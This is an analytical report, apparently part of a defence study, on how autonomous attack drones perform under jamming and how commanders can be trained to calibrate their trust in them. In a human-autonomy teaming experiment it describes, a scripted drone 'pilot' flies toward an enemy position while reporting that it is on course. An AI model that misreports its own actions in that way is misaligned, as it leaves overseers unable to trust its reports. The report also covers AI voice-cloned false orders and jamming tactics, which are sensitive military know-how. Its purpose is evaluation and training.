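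Trent Emeneker, who managed the project, said it was too early to tell why the drones had underperformed, because jamming and software bugs interact. The trial shows that these prototypes were not ready, but it can't establish how much of the trouble jamming caused.

### How weak jamming makes a drone look sound

One drone in Alaska, a small Neros quadcopter called the Archer, did very well. It hovered about three metres above the soldiers' heads while they tried to jam it, and its radio changed frequency each time they attacked. The radio may well be good, but the old jammers had struggled against modern radios in general. The drone's position may also have helped. If the jammers had upright rod aerials, as Stockman's description of slender microphones on tripods suggests, they would have sent most of their power sideways and little straight up.

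Suppose a drone loses its control link when jamming is ten times as strong as the operator's signal. If the jamming at a trial is only three times as strong, the drone completes all 59 of its flights, and its maker can truthfully advertise 59 missions under live jamming. The drone would still lose its link on every flight against an enemy whose jamming is 30 times as strong as the signal.

Testers can check that the jamming is strong enough by first flying an ordinary drone that they know to be vulnerable. If it survives, the jamming is too weak for a meaningful test. They can then raise the power until the drone under test fails. The failure point is more useful than a series of passed tests because a commander can compare it with what intelligence staff know about the enemy's jammers.

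The problem of weak, old equipment extends beyond one division. Albon cites a 2021 report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which found that most tests used old threat systems instead of modern ones that software can reprogram. The new American ranges may help if testers publish the strength of the jamming as well as the number of flights.

### Jammed brigades at the National Training Center

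At the National Training Center, in California's Mojave Desert, visiting Army brigades fight a resident opposing force, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment. Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026), which draws on interviews with the regiment's current and former officers, reports that the regiment jams visitors with equipment ranging from backpack sets to copies of high-powered Russian systems. It mainly targets the brigade's communications.

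The regiment can't block those communications completely. A new satellite system for battalion headquarters and above is particularly hard to jam, and lower units can fall back on other networks. Army doctrine calls for four networks: primary, alternative, contingency and emergency. But a staff used to a live digital map may have to work from crackling voice calls or text messages. Decisions slow down, and parts of the brigade move without coordination, which lets the regiment destroy them one at a time.

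Inexperienced visiting drone operators also revealed their positions by leaving their own GPS coordinates on the screen. The regiment could tune in to the video feed, read the coordinates and launch a simulated strike. It has also used AI to imitate visiting commanders' voices and issue false orders. Such fakes threaten the rule that a person may cancel a drone's attack during any contact, however brief. An enemy who can fake a cancellation message can call off every attack, so the drone has to verify who sent it.

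Colonel Kevin Black, who commands the regiment, credits its own performance to junior leaders who switch networks without waiting for approval or technical help. They also get far more practice than most. The information warfare chief, Captain Jake Thomas, averages eight to ten simulated battles a year.

The officers were describing opponents they usually beat, and they gave no count of brigades or failures. They described staffs and radios, so their account doesn't show whether an autonomous drone would have worked. It does suggest that once messages slow down, a commander could misuse even a drone that works well.

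At the Ivy Mass exercise in Colorado in May 2026, the opposing force used a dozen high-powered jammers against the 4th Infantry Division and had great success when it degraded communications instead of blocking them. Soldiers assumed their equipment was faulty and spent their time troubleshooting. They did not at first use the sensors that could have detected a jammer, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces*.

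A drone operator could easily make the same mistake, repeatedly restarting the ground station while the drone flew on. The switch to the degraded column of the delegation table should therefore depend on the measured quality of the link, whatever the operator thinks is wrong. An all-clear from a jamming detector is not conclusive either. An electronic warfare technician at Ivy Mass said his brigade's portable set had difficulty assessing jamming at certain frequencies.

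Domestic restrictions prevented live GPS jamming at Ivy Mass, but other devices imitated it. Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who led the opposing force, said his troops were only moderately more experienced than the soldiers they attacked. An enemy with years of practice might do considerably better than they did.

### Project Convergence Capstone 6

From 20 to 29 July 2026, nearly 10,000 troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand faced the same resident regiment in the Mojave. They tested more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*.

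The regiment jammed some of the drones. Soldiers told DefenseScoop (*More reach, more to carry, more to learn*, 2026) that the video went "wonky" until they flew the drones above the jamming. Climbing can take a drone out of a jammer's beam or give it a clearer path to its operator, but it can also expose the drone to a jammer that a ridge had blocked, so flying higher is not a safe general rule. A Shadow surveillance aircraft kept its connection when the regiment tried to disrupt its frequencies, but that result is hard to judge without knowing how strong the jamming was.

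Much of the trouble had other causes. Anduril's Bolt-M, a small attack drone, overheated if it hovered for long while searching. Other drones lost their links behind ridges. Anduril lists the Bolt-M's range as more than 12 miles (19 kilometres), but one operator had flown it less than half that far, and the infantry company's mission needs about 11 kilometres. Heat and terrain partly explain the short flights, but soldiers also had to share the airspace with the rest of the division and chose shorter flights to fit in more of them.

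Scouts worked hard to keep the drones connected. When an Archer flew out of range of its tripod antenna, a spotter guided it back by eye, or somebody carried the antenna up a hill. One scout, Specialist Christopher Frank, admitted that this "might not be the smartest thing", presumably because an enemy could see them. GeekWeek's *Ćwiczenia USA. Test pokazał ograniczenia nowych technologii*, a Polish summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says some systems were less independent than the word "autonomous" implied. Soldiers still had to manage flights, deal with problems and restore links. Sky News Arabia, summarising the same report, says soldiers flew the drones for limited periods and did not fully use the autonomous functions.

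The exercise hardly tested autonomy, so it doesn't show that autonomy failed. The military required a person to take part in every AI-enabled decision on the Bolt-M. Scouts who ran uphill to restore a link never found out what the drone would have done without one. Testing how the drone behaved after losing its link would have required the scouts to leave the antenna where it was.

The division kept the manufacturers' staff out of the training area. This made the exercise more like combat, but it also meant the manufacturers could not immediately tell a malfunction from an operator's mistake. A spokesperson for Teledyne FLIR, which makes the Rogue 1 drone, said soldiers had received very little training on it, and he called one operator's report of a 30-second delay "suspect". His company has an interest in defending the drone, but lack of training is a plausible explanation for some of the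 problems.

The Army Test and Evaluation Command compared soldiers' comments with digital logs, which is a good way to settle such disputes. But it focused on the division's new command network and had no results to share when DefenseScoop asked. We can learn little about jamming from the simulated forces that filled out the battle, because the Army was still developing its ability to simulate complex network disruption, according to *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026).

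Colonel Jim Howard, who heads the British Army's trials group, said that extensive jamming had helped commanders find the limits of new systems and ways to operate when they couldn't rely on communications. Commanders can learn this even from an exercise that yields no usable failure rate.

### Separating jamming from heat, batteries, terrain and software

Drones can go silent at a jammed exercise for reasons other than jamming, though jamming is the obvious explanation. The Mojave drones had several other reasons to fail, including temperatures that reached 50.5°C and lithium-ion batteries that performed poorly in that heat. *11th Airborne Division Conducts Groundbreaking UAS Experimentation in Alaska* (Roth, 2025) describes a later event where soldiers found that cold also affects batteries.

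The most direct check is to repeat the flight with the jammer off. If the link still drops behind the same ridge, the ridge is probably the cause. Testers can also run the recorded camera and navigation data through the same software on a bench. If the software makes the same mistake there, the radio was not the immediate cause, although jamming may have sent the drone somewhere its software handled badly.

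Causes can also combine. Suppose testers fly a drone ten times in each of four conditions, with these failures.

| | Jammer off | Jammer on |
|---|---|---|
| Cool morning | 1 | 3 |
| Hot afternoon | 3 | 8 |

There was one failure without jamming or heat. Jamming alone adds two and heat alone adds two, so the two together should produce about five. They produced eight, and the other three need both conditions. A likely mechanism is that the drone loses its link, hovers to wait for it and overheats. A better radio, a better cooling system, or a link-loss setting that made the drone circle instead of hover would each prevent these three failures. If the testers had flown only on cool mornings without jamming and hot afternoons with it, they would probably have blamed jamming for all seven extra failures.

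Ten flights per condition are too few to estimate rates precisely, but enough to suggest what to study next. The Army could try a smaller version of this test at any exercise by switching the jammers off for an hour at midday and an hour at dawn.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both armies jam as hard as they can and adapt to each other's methods. Ukrainian units have responded partly by letting software steer the last stretch of an attack. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes the underlying figures from the paper's author, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government: the success rate rises from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

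The multiple fits only the upper end of the starting range. A rise from 20 per cent to 70 or 80 is a 3.5- to 4-fold increase, while a rise from 10 per cent would be 7- to 8-fold. Bondar also attributes part of the gain to removing the need for a skilled pilot, so the gain doesn't measure resistance to jamming alone. A force with well-trained pilots might see a smaller improvement.

The same CSIS report gives a more specific reason to expect an improvement. Software that once recognised targets from 300 metres now does so from an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two in ideal conditions. A jammer that cuts the link 500 metres from a target will stop a drone that must get within 300 metres to lock on, but not one that has already locked on at a kilometre.

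People who use or build these systems describe their limits. A drone pilot with Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting system his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and performed poorly against vehicles moving over uneven ground. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with the National Guard described current capabilities as "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance. Bondar herself thinks drone autonomy still falls short of its promise, Defense Daily reports.

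This evidence supports letting software fly the drone over the last kilometre after a person has chosen the target. It gives much less support to the infantry company's plan, in which the drone searches for 18 minutes and chooses the target itself.

Terminal guidance has also spread to larger drones. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes Ukraine's use of the American-developed Hornet and similar drones, which travel 30 to 200 kilometres and home in on their targets semi-autonomously. Analysts counted 130 strikes by such drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, which shows that drones are getting through but not what share of them succeed.

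### Fibre-optic control

Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin glass fibre, which carries the video and the commands. Radio jamming can't affect that link, so the operator can still make every decision that he or she would make without jamming. This may be the best answer to jamming for a commander who distrusts the software. Schwennesen's *Ukraine’s DIY drones defy Russian jamming* describes fibre-optic drones as a substantial and growing share of those that carry munitions.

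Russian forces also use fibre-optic drones for ambushes. The Institute for the Study of War cites Ukrainian reports of "sleeper" drones that lie beside supply routes until a target approaches. A radio-controlled drone could lie there too, but a jammer on the approaching vehicle might block the order to take off.

Price limits the use of fibre-optic control. A 50-kilometre spool that used to cost about $300 now costs about $2,500, The Kyiv Independent reports, while a whole radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. The drone must also carry the spool, and the fibre can snag or break. On the company's mission, the fibre would have to run over a ridge and follow every turn of the search. The drone would still need link-loss rules in case the fibre broke, so the commander would have to fill in the last column of the table. The advantage may not last either, because countermeasures were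 already in development by October 2025, according to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal.

### The missing launches

Published missions are seldom a full record of those flown. Units and manufacturers are glad to release video of a hit, but a drone that loses its link ten kilometres out may leave nothing to release, and an army has good reason to hide which jammer defeated it.

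Suppose a unit launches 100 drones. Forty vanish on the way, 60 reach the target area and 45 of those hit. The unit releases videos of all 45 hits and five of the misses. Counting the videos gives a success rate of 90 per cent, but the rate is 75 per cent among drones that arrived and 45 per cent among all launches. A company about to cross open ground needs the last figure. For the 130 strikes in May, that figure would be 65 per cent if there were 200 launches but only 10 per cent if there were 1,300.

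Estimates for other drones can be far lower than 70 to 80 per cent. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, that about 10 per cent of Ukraine's long-range attack drones reach their targets even when Russian air defences are saturated or broken through. This doesn't contradict Bondar's figure, because those drones fly much further and face missiles as well as jamming, and terminal guidance can't help the ones lost on the way.

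Manufacturers' figures need particular care. Brandon Tseng, president of the American company Shield AI, claims that the vast majority of military systems, "if not 99%", fail when GPS and communications are jammed. *Up to 99% of today's autonomous military systems fail in GPS-denied environments* (Taylor, 2026) reports this claim but gives no count of systems to support it. The remedy Tseng proposes is software that Shield AI sells.

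Tseng suggests a useful test: asking a company for its last ten missions in Ukraine. He weakens the test slightly by then asking for the last ten in Iran "that were successful", which any company with ten successes could supply. A better test would cover consecutive missions from a period the evaluator chooses, including those in which drones vanished. Even ten straight successes would demonstrate only about 74 per cent reliability by the earlier formula.

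Supply records offer an independent check. If a unit drew 100 drones in a month and has 20 left, it has to account for the other 80, whether or not anybody filmed them. Some will have crashed in training or gone to another unit. Armies do not yet seem to do this accounting together. The Australian Army Research Centre says nations' learning from Ukraine is "largely unstructured and fragmented".

The commander should also ask how units chose their missions. Experienced crews avoid the worst jamming when they can, so even a complete record may consist mostly of missions in easier conditions.

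### Testing in Ukraine, for and against

Emeneker's first choice of site for the trial eventually held in Alaska was Ukraine. He said there was "no better place in the world to test". The jamming there is current and is done by forces trying to win a war. Companies can fly repeatedly, and soldiers can tell them what failed. The Archer's maker has an office in Ukraine, which may help explain why its radio did so well, although one hover over old jammers is weak evidence of the radio's performance.

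Chris Bonzagni, a former DIU manager, says many of the first American drones sent to Ukraine failed because they were outdated or easy to jam. He now runs a business that helps companies test there, so he has an interest in recommending it, though Albon quotes him as saying that smaller start-ups, unlike well-funded ones, cannot pay for the time and equipment required. The Pentagon has long been wary of formal involvement. After Donald Trump's election in November 2024, strained relations with Kyiv made approval even less likely, and DIU gave up the idea.

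War also interrupts testing. Artemis included two Ukrainian drone makers, each paired with an American software company. One had already met its contract's test requirements, but the other had to rebuild after a Russian attack destroyed its production facilities.

Even a company with the money and permission to test in Ukraine would be testing mainly against Russian equipment over Ukrainian ground. A drone's radio may cope with one army's jamming technique and fail against another's, although Tseng argues that Ukraine and Iran present essentially the same electronic warfare environment, and GPS and communications are jammed in both. Location matters even more for target recognition, since a program trained to recognize targets in Ukrainian fields may do worse in a desert or a Pacific port.

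Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS, told DefenseScoop that Ukrainian troops hold static positions and know roughly where the enemy is, while an expeditionary force often would not. Scouts in the Mojave began with 11 batteries for one Archer drone and cut them to two after a day of carrying them uphill. A unit with two batteries can't keep launching another drone whenever jamming defeats the last, as Ukrainian crews do.

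It is also hard to run controlled tests at the front. Testers cannot make Russian forces repeat the previous day's jamming, and Ukrainian units have more urgent work than flying 59 identical missions to collect statistics for a foreign company. Combat is useful for exposing weaknesses that the maker had not imagined, but a test range is better for measuring how often they occur and checking whether a repair worked.

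Sky News Arabia reports that Ukrainian drone operators knocked an American armoured brigade out of a simulated battle during an exercise in Germany earlier in 2026. Inviting such crews to a jamming event would bring some of their skill and cunning to the range without sending a company to the front, though the jamming would still have to stay within the range's permits.

### Early signs of failure

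Many of these failures give some warning before a drone is lost or a trial goes wrong. The table lists signs an evaluator can look for, with a check to make before naming the cause.

| Failure | Early sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming of the control link | Video stutters and commands lag as noise at the receiver rises | Repeat the route with the jammer off |
| Partial jamming mistaken for a fault | Several radios slow down together; restarting them does not help | Use jamming sensors before troubleshooting |
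| Loss of satellite navigation | Fewer usable satellites; growing position error | Compare with a camera fix or tracking radar |
| Spoofing | Position looks precise but disagrees with landmarks | Feed the recorded signal to the receiver on a bench |
| Terrain blocking the link | Contact drops at the same place on every flight | Move the antenna, with the jammer off |
| Overheating | Temperature climbs while the drone hovers | Repeat at dawn, or keep the drone moving |
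| Weak battery | Voltage falls early; flights shorten in heat or cold | Fly a fresh battery at a mild temperature |
| Software fault | The same error follows the same input | Replay the flight data on a bench |
| Operator error | The problem follows one operator from drone to drone | Swap operators |
| Wrong target | The lock jumps between objects; the log says "hit" without naming the vehicle | Compare the vehicle hit with the one assigned |
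| Jamming too weak to test the drone | Nothing fails, including old equipment | Fly a drone known to be vulnerable |
| Incomplete record | Plenty of hits, but no number of launches | Count the drones issued and those left |

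## Training commanders towards calibrated trust

A commander whose drone has lost its link cannot check a screen or a log for early signs of failure, as an evaluator can, and must act on expectations formed before launch. Training should make those expectations match what the drone does. In 2003, American air defence crews who had been trained to expect too much of their system killed three allied airmen.

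### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an air defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar detects and can recommend or carry out an attack. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to him, but nobody was hurt.

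The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss (Ministry of Defence, 2004) found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It had concentrated on generic threats rather than the particular weapons Iraq had, and had not taught them to spot false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

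Training was only one of several causes. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the rules of engagement and airspace procedures did not make up for that. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to rely on a neighbouring battery's link to headquarters. They lacked a wider picture of the surrounding air traffic and had little information with which to check the system's identification.

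In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles and almost certainly destroyed at least eight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same campaign, or more than 4,500 for each missile engaged. Trusting the software makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when nearly everything approaching is hostile, but when many friendly aircraft are flying, even a very rare misclassification will eventually kill someone.

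John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot for decades and studied the shootdowns for the Army. In *Patriot Wars*, published by CNAS in 2017, he argued that automation had turned crews into monitors while their training was still mostly routine drills. Tests years earlier had shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but the Army had not resolved the problem or prepared crews for it. He wanted crews to practise judging unusual cases.

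Doubt can also be dangerous. If an anti-radiation missile is real, a crew that waits to check whether it is an aircraft may be killed within a minute, so telling crews to be more sceptical is poor training unless they also learn when to be sceptical. The Patriot crew could still have held fire, but the company commander makes the equivalent mistake during planning, by giving the drone permission that nobody can withdraw later.

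### Why the operator cannot train alone

Hepworth and colleagues cite Australian doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. An operator can learn much about the drone on the commander's behalf but can't take over any of these. The operator also has little left to do once the link fails, which is when the commander's hardest decisions begin, such as whether the company should cross at 05:36 and whether to use the battalion's smoke on guns that the drone may already have destroyed.

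When a commander and an operator train together, they find out what each does not know. The operator may know that the drone often turns back in low cloud, but not that the crossing depends on the drone. The commander may have set a sensible area limit without knowing how far the drone drifts.

According to Anania and colleagues, the Defense Science Board recommended in 2012 including autonomous systems in war games and training before deployment. It also called for training that would "explicitly build trust" in them. Building trust is the wrong goal if a drone performs poorly, and a commander who finishes the course trusting it less may have understood the trial results correctly.

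### Six steps to a mission without contact

The sequence below assumes the company's drone, with inert munitions. Nobody has tested this exact sequence, so the thresholds are only starting points.

| Step | What the commander decides | What the trainers record | When to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learn the limits | Which conditions rule out an attack without contact | The limits in the commander's own words, beside the trial results | Repeat if a limit on attacks is missing |
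| 2. Predict its behaviour | What the drone will do in 20 cases, and where it will be ten minutes later | Each prediction, beside what the drone's software did | To step 1 after any wrong prediction about an attack |
| 3. Watch it with a full link | When he or she would have stepped in | The time and reason each time | To step 2 if the drone surprises the commander |
| 4. Lose the link under supervision | Whether to wait, carry on or change the plan | The commander's estimate, every five minutes, of where the drone is and what it is doing | To step 3 if two estimates are badly wrong |
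| 5. Meet planned and unplanned failures | Whether the plan still works, and what replaces the drone | When the commander first suspected a failure, and why | To whichever step should have taught the missing knowledge |
| 6. Command a whole mission without contact | Whether to send the drone, within what limits, and when to cross | Every order and assumption, with times | To step 5 if the plan depended on an unconfirmed success |

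Training should start with the drone's failures, grouped by the conditions in which they occurred. A commander who has seen film of the drone attacking a combine harvester will probably remember the limit on target types better than one who has read it on a slide.

The second step reverses the back briefing that Madison and colleagues describe. A drone can't explain its plan, so the commander explains it instead, and the trainers then run the drone's software to check the explanation. The cases need to vary, because if the drone returns home in 18 of the 20, a commander who answers "it returns" every time will score 90 per cent while knowing almost nothing about the drone. For the recognition program, the trainers should use cases from field trials whose results the commander has not seen.

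In the third step, the drone must fly in its lost-link mode without the operator steering, even though the link is working. Otherwise the commander learns how the operator flies instead of how the drone behaves on its own. The commander can watch the live feed as the drone chooses a detour or rejects a target, and say aloud "I would have stopped it there". A safety pilot can still intervene.

In the fourth step, the commander's screen goes dark while the trainers follow the drone by tracking radar or a separate link. In the fifth, the trainers first announce each failure so that the staff can practise the response, then introduce failures without warning. Some runs should contain no failure, or the staff will learn to treat every loss of contact as one. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on crews who control vessels from a distance, reports that teams of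 people and machines coordinate worse than all-human teams, especially when something unexpected happens. The review attributes this partly to software that does not anticipate what its teammates will need.

In the last step, the link to battalion also fails. Trainers have to accept a decision not to launch as a possible right answer, because commanders will learn to launch if every successful run ends with a launch.

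### What the after-action review has to show

In an after-action review, participants compare what they planned with what happened and work out why the two differed. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples in 2013 and found that such debriefs improved performance by about 25 per cent on average. Keiser and Arthur's larger analysis of 61 studies in 2021 also found a substantial benefit. Neither analysis covered trust in a machine that nobody could see. Reviewing a mission with such a machine is harder because the participants can't describe the most important part of it.

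Suppose the company postpones its crossing, uses smoke and gets over the open ground without a loss. Everyone is pleased with the drone until the log shows that it found no guns, spent six minutes circling a harvester and nearly attacked it. Without the log, the staff would have come to trust the drone more when they should have trusted it less. The log can also show that a drone was right to bring its munitions home because there was a van beside each gun.

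Before opening the log, the trainers should ask the commander to write down what he or she thinks the drone did, because people who already know the answer tend to remember having expected it. The trainers can then compare three timelines: the drone's actions, the information that reached the commander, and the commander's beliefs at the time. In the company's worked example, the drone destroyed a gun at 05:14 and declined to attack another at 05:19, and the commander knew of neither. If the commander had assumed at 05:20 that all three guns were gone, the trainers should find out where that assumption came from.

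The log should include near misses, such as a vehicle that scored just below the program's threshold for identifying a gun. If the drone crashes, the log may be lost, and the trainers will need tracking radar, observers near the search area or a copy of the data sent over a separate link to establish what happened. If they have none of these, they should record the outcome as unknown, because the unit will soon treat a confident guess by the senior person present as something that happened.

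A review also has to judge the decision separately from its result. The trainers can keep the commander's plan unchanged and ask what would have happened if the drone had missed or never reached the box. A crossing that would have been disastrous in half of those cases was a bad decision, even if the company got across. Some findings should go to the manufacturer. Anania and colleagues note that the Defense Science Board also wanted all the services to share one system for passing operators' experiences back to designers.

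### F-16 pilots and the automatic pull-up

Trust can also develop well. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged fighter into the ground because they become disoriented or black out in a hard turn. When the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) calculates that a crash is imminent, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

Too little trust in automation can also kill. *ASASI's Distrust of Automation (2021)*, a set of slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, describes pilots' "fierce resistance" to the system despite its potential to save their lives. The slides also use a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed seven Marines and four National Guardsmen to ask why crews are reluctant to use automation.

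In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 experimental test pilots about what had led them to trust the system. The main factor was the absence of false alarms. During development, pilots had flown towards terrain, pulled up at the last moment they found comfortable, and then rated their anxiety. The engineers used the term "nuisance budget" for the time between that moment and the last one at which the automatic manoeuvre would still clear the ground. If pilots normally pull up two seconds before the last possible moment, a system that acts within those two seconds will not interrupt a pilot who has the situation under control.

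Trainers could borrow this method by showing a commander a replay in which the drone's likely position error gradually rises, and asking when he or she would withdraw permission to attack. If the commander would stop at 60 metres and the drone's limit is 100, the limit allows more risk than the commander would accept, and it is much better to discover this in a classroom than during an attack.

The test pilots also trusted the system because they had seen it work and it flew the recovery they had been taught. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in one test programme the aircraft made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014), who studied the engineers' side of the programme, credit part of its success to a close fit between the cultures of the engineers and the test pilots.

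Test pilots are an unusual group, so the later studies of ordinary squadrons matter more. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, reported the first year of a planned four-year interview study of operational F-16 pilots. They judged the pilots' trust generally appropriate, with a "healthy skepticism". In a survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, *Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* (2019) found that pilots who considered the system useful were much more likely to use it.

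Evidence that Auto GCAS is useful has continued to grow. The Australian slides, which the US Air Force cleared for release in 2017, list four confirmed saves. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the number at 13.

Pilots have unusually good conditions for learning about the system. They are in the aircraft when it acts, know the result within seconds and can tell the squadron that evening. The company commander may wait forty minutes for a result, or never get one. More recent cockpit research addresses a different problem. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft (2026)*, for example, explores how pilots can divide their attention between watching an autopilot and doing other tasks, but a commander without a link to the system cannot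 watch it at all.

### Crews warned to expect mistakes

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested training more directly in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, an experiment with simulated drones. They put 60 people into 30 crews, each with one participant navigating and another photographing targets. The participants believed that software was flying the drone, but the pilot was an experimenter in another room following a script.

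All crews had 30 minutes of slides and a 40-minute practice mission. Ten crews received only basic instruction. Another ten practised with a pilot that sent and requested information after 20 seconds instead of 60, to encourage prompt communication. The researchers warned the last ten that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. They made it respond late during practice and told the crews to keep trying when it did.

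Each crew then flew five 40-minute missions. The first had no failures, and the other four had two each. Some were equipment failures, such as a screen losing its flight data or the photographer losing the ability to message the pilot. Others were failures of the pilot itself. In the last mission, it flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course.

The crews whose practice had encouraged prompt communication overcame more of the pilot's failures than the crews with basic training. The forewarned crews did not, but after the fifth mission they agreed more strongly than either of the other groups with the statement "I trusted the pilot". A longer questionnaire, which also covered qualities such as benevolence and integrity, found no significant difference.

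Johnson and colleagues interpret the steadier trust as a sign of calibration. They may be right, but by then the pilot had misunderstood messages, given up on a target and flown towards the enemy. Some loss of trust would have been reasonable, and the crews that reported less trust may have been better calibrated. The experiment can't settle this because the crews had to rely on the pilot whether or not they trusted it, whereas the company commander has a choice, at least before launch. The groups were also small, as the researchers acknowledge.

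The forewarned crews expected mistakes and had been told to keep trying, but they were no better than crews with basic training at overcoming the pilot's failures. The crews that did better had practised exchanging routine information promptly. Neither kind of extra training helped crews deal with failed equipment, which required them to find a new route for information. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the crews had practised a narrow routine and had no experience of improvising around it. The fifth step of the sequence should therefore include failures for which the staff have no drill.

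### Exposure, explanation and visible failure

Trainers need to know what makes commanders' trust accurate, but much of the research on trust in robots is about what raises or lowers it. Hancock, Billings and colleagues pooled the available experiments and surveys on this question in 2011 and found that a robot's performance and attributes mattered most. The average correlation between trust and the factors they examined was 0.26, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. An updated analysis by Hancock's group, published in 2021, identified further influences, including characteristics of the person and the situation.

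*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, most of which took place in laboratories. Some research has been done in the field, including *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues), which applied measures of team trust to crews during live-fire gunnery at Fort Carson in 2020.

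Exposure to an autonomous system teaches commanders only what happens during it, so more exposure won't necessarily build the right trust, as people who want to sell or field these systems often say it will. It does help, and seeing Auto-GCAS work was one of the main reasons the test pilots accepted it. But if a drone fails on 5 per cent of flights, a captain who commands twelve flights has a 54 per cent chance of seeing no failures. The Army had operated Patriots for about two decades before 2003, and that experience didn't prepare the crews for a friendly aircraft that looked like a missile. A few dozen flights chosen to include the drone's weak points, with the results known afterwards, would teach commanders more than several hundred ordinary ones.

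Choosing flights this way can mislead commanders, since one who meets a failure in every second exercise may come to expect one on every second mission. Trainers should tell commanders that the failures were arranged, and give them the actual failure rate from the trials.

Explanations have a similar record. The test pilots liked two arrows on their display that moved towards each other as an automatic recovery approached, because the arrows showed them it was coming. But Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might use the arrows to judge how low they could safely go and take greater risks. Ho and colleagues later found that the cue could change how operational pilots flew. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* suggests that pilots short of time may do better with a brief reason and a level of confidence than with a full explanation.

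An explanation can also persuade people to trust a bad machine. In experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues published in 2003, students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated aid. Telling them why the aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it and their reliance on it, even when this was unwarranted. An explanation should therefore end with a test in which the commander predicts where the machine will fail, because people can repeat an explanation without understanding it. For example, a commander who has been told that a program struggles with shadows could look at ten photographs and pick out the ones it will get wrong.

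The same experiments help explain why people fear that showing failures will destroy trust. Students who saw the aid make errors came to distrust even a reliable aid, unless they had been told why it might err. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* reports that trust can fall sharply after a visible error, but that such errors sometimes help people learn and calibrate their trust better over time. Among the F-16 pilots, scepticism and appropriate trust went together.

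Experience seems to help people avoid losing trust in other machines when one fails. In a study of fighter pilots working with simulated drones, experienced pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. The researchers found no evidence that bad experiences with one technology affected opinions of others, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Results from students may not apply to soldiers. Kox's *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* found that attempts to repair trust after a machine's error affected the two groups differently.

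Trust that survives failures too easily is also a worry. Ho and colleagues list pilots' habit of blaming hardware for faults among the factors that shaped their trust. This habit is harmless when the hardware is to blame, but a commander who blames every missed target on a bad battery can keep trusting the software however badly it performs.

### What human and dog teams can teach

Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research on "perturbation training", in which instructors disrupt a team's usual coordination, for example by cutting a communication channel it relies on. The training helped all-human teams cope with new conditions. The company's staff can train this way by working without radio contact with battalion one night and without their most experienced operator the next.

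Wood, who compares autonomous systems to working dogs, draws on a distinction between performance trust, which is trust in someone's reliability and capability, and moral trust, which is trust in their sincerity and ethics. A commander who trusts a lieutenant in both ways can expect the lieutenant to report their own mistakes, but has to rely on whoever reads a drone's log to learn about the drone's mistakes.

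A study of dog handlers also suggests that trainers' expectations can distort the results of a test. In 2011 Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer asked 18 handlers to search rooms with dogs trained to detect drugs or explosives. The rooms contained neither, but the researchers had told the handlers that pieces of paper marked where a scent was hidden. The handlers reported more alerts at the marked places than elsewhere. Either the dogs had picked up cues from the handlers, or the handlers had seen what they expected.

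A commander can pick up cues from a trainer in much the same way. If a trainer standing by the map table knows that the drone has crashed, a raised eyebrow may be enough to make the commander delay the crossing. The person who knows what the drone is doing should therefore sit in another tent.

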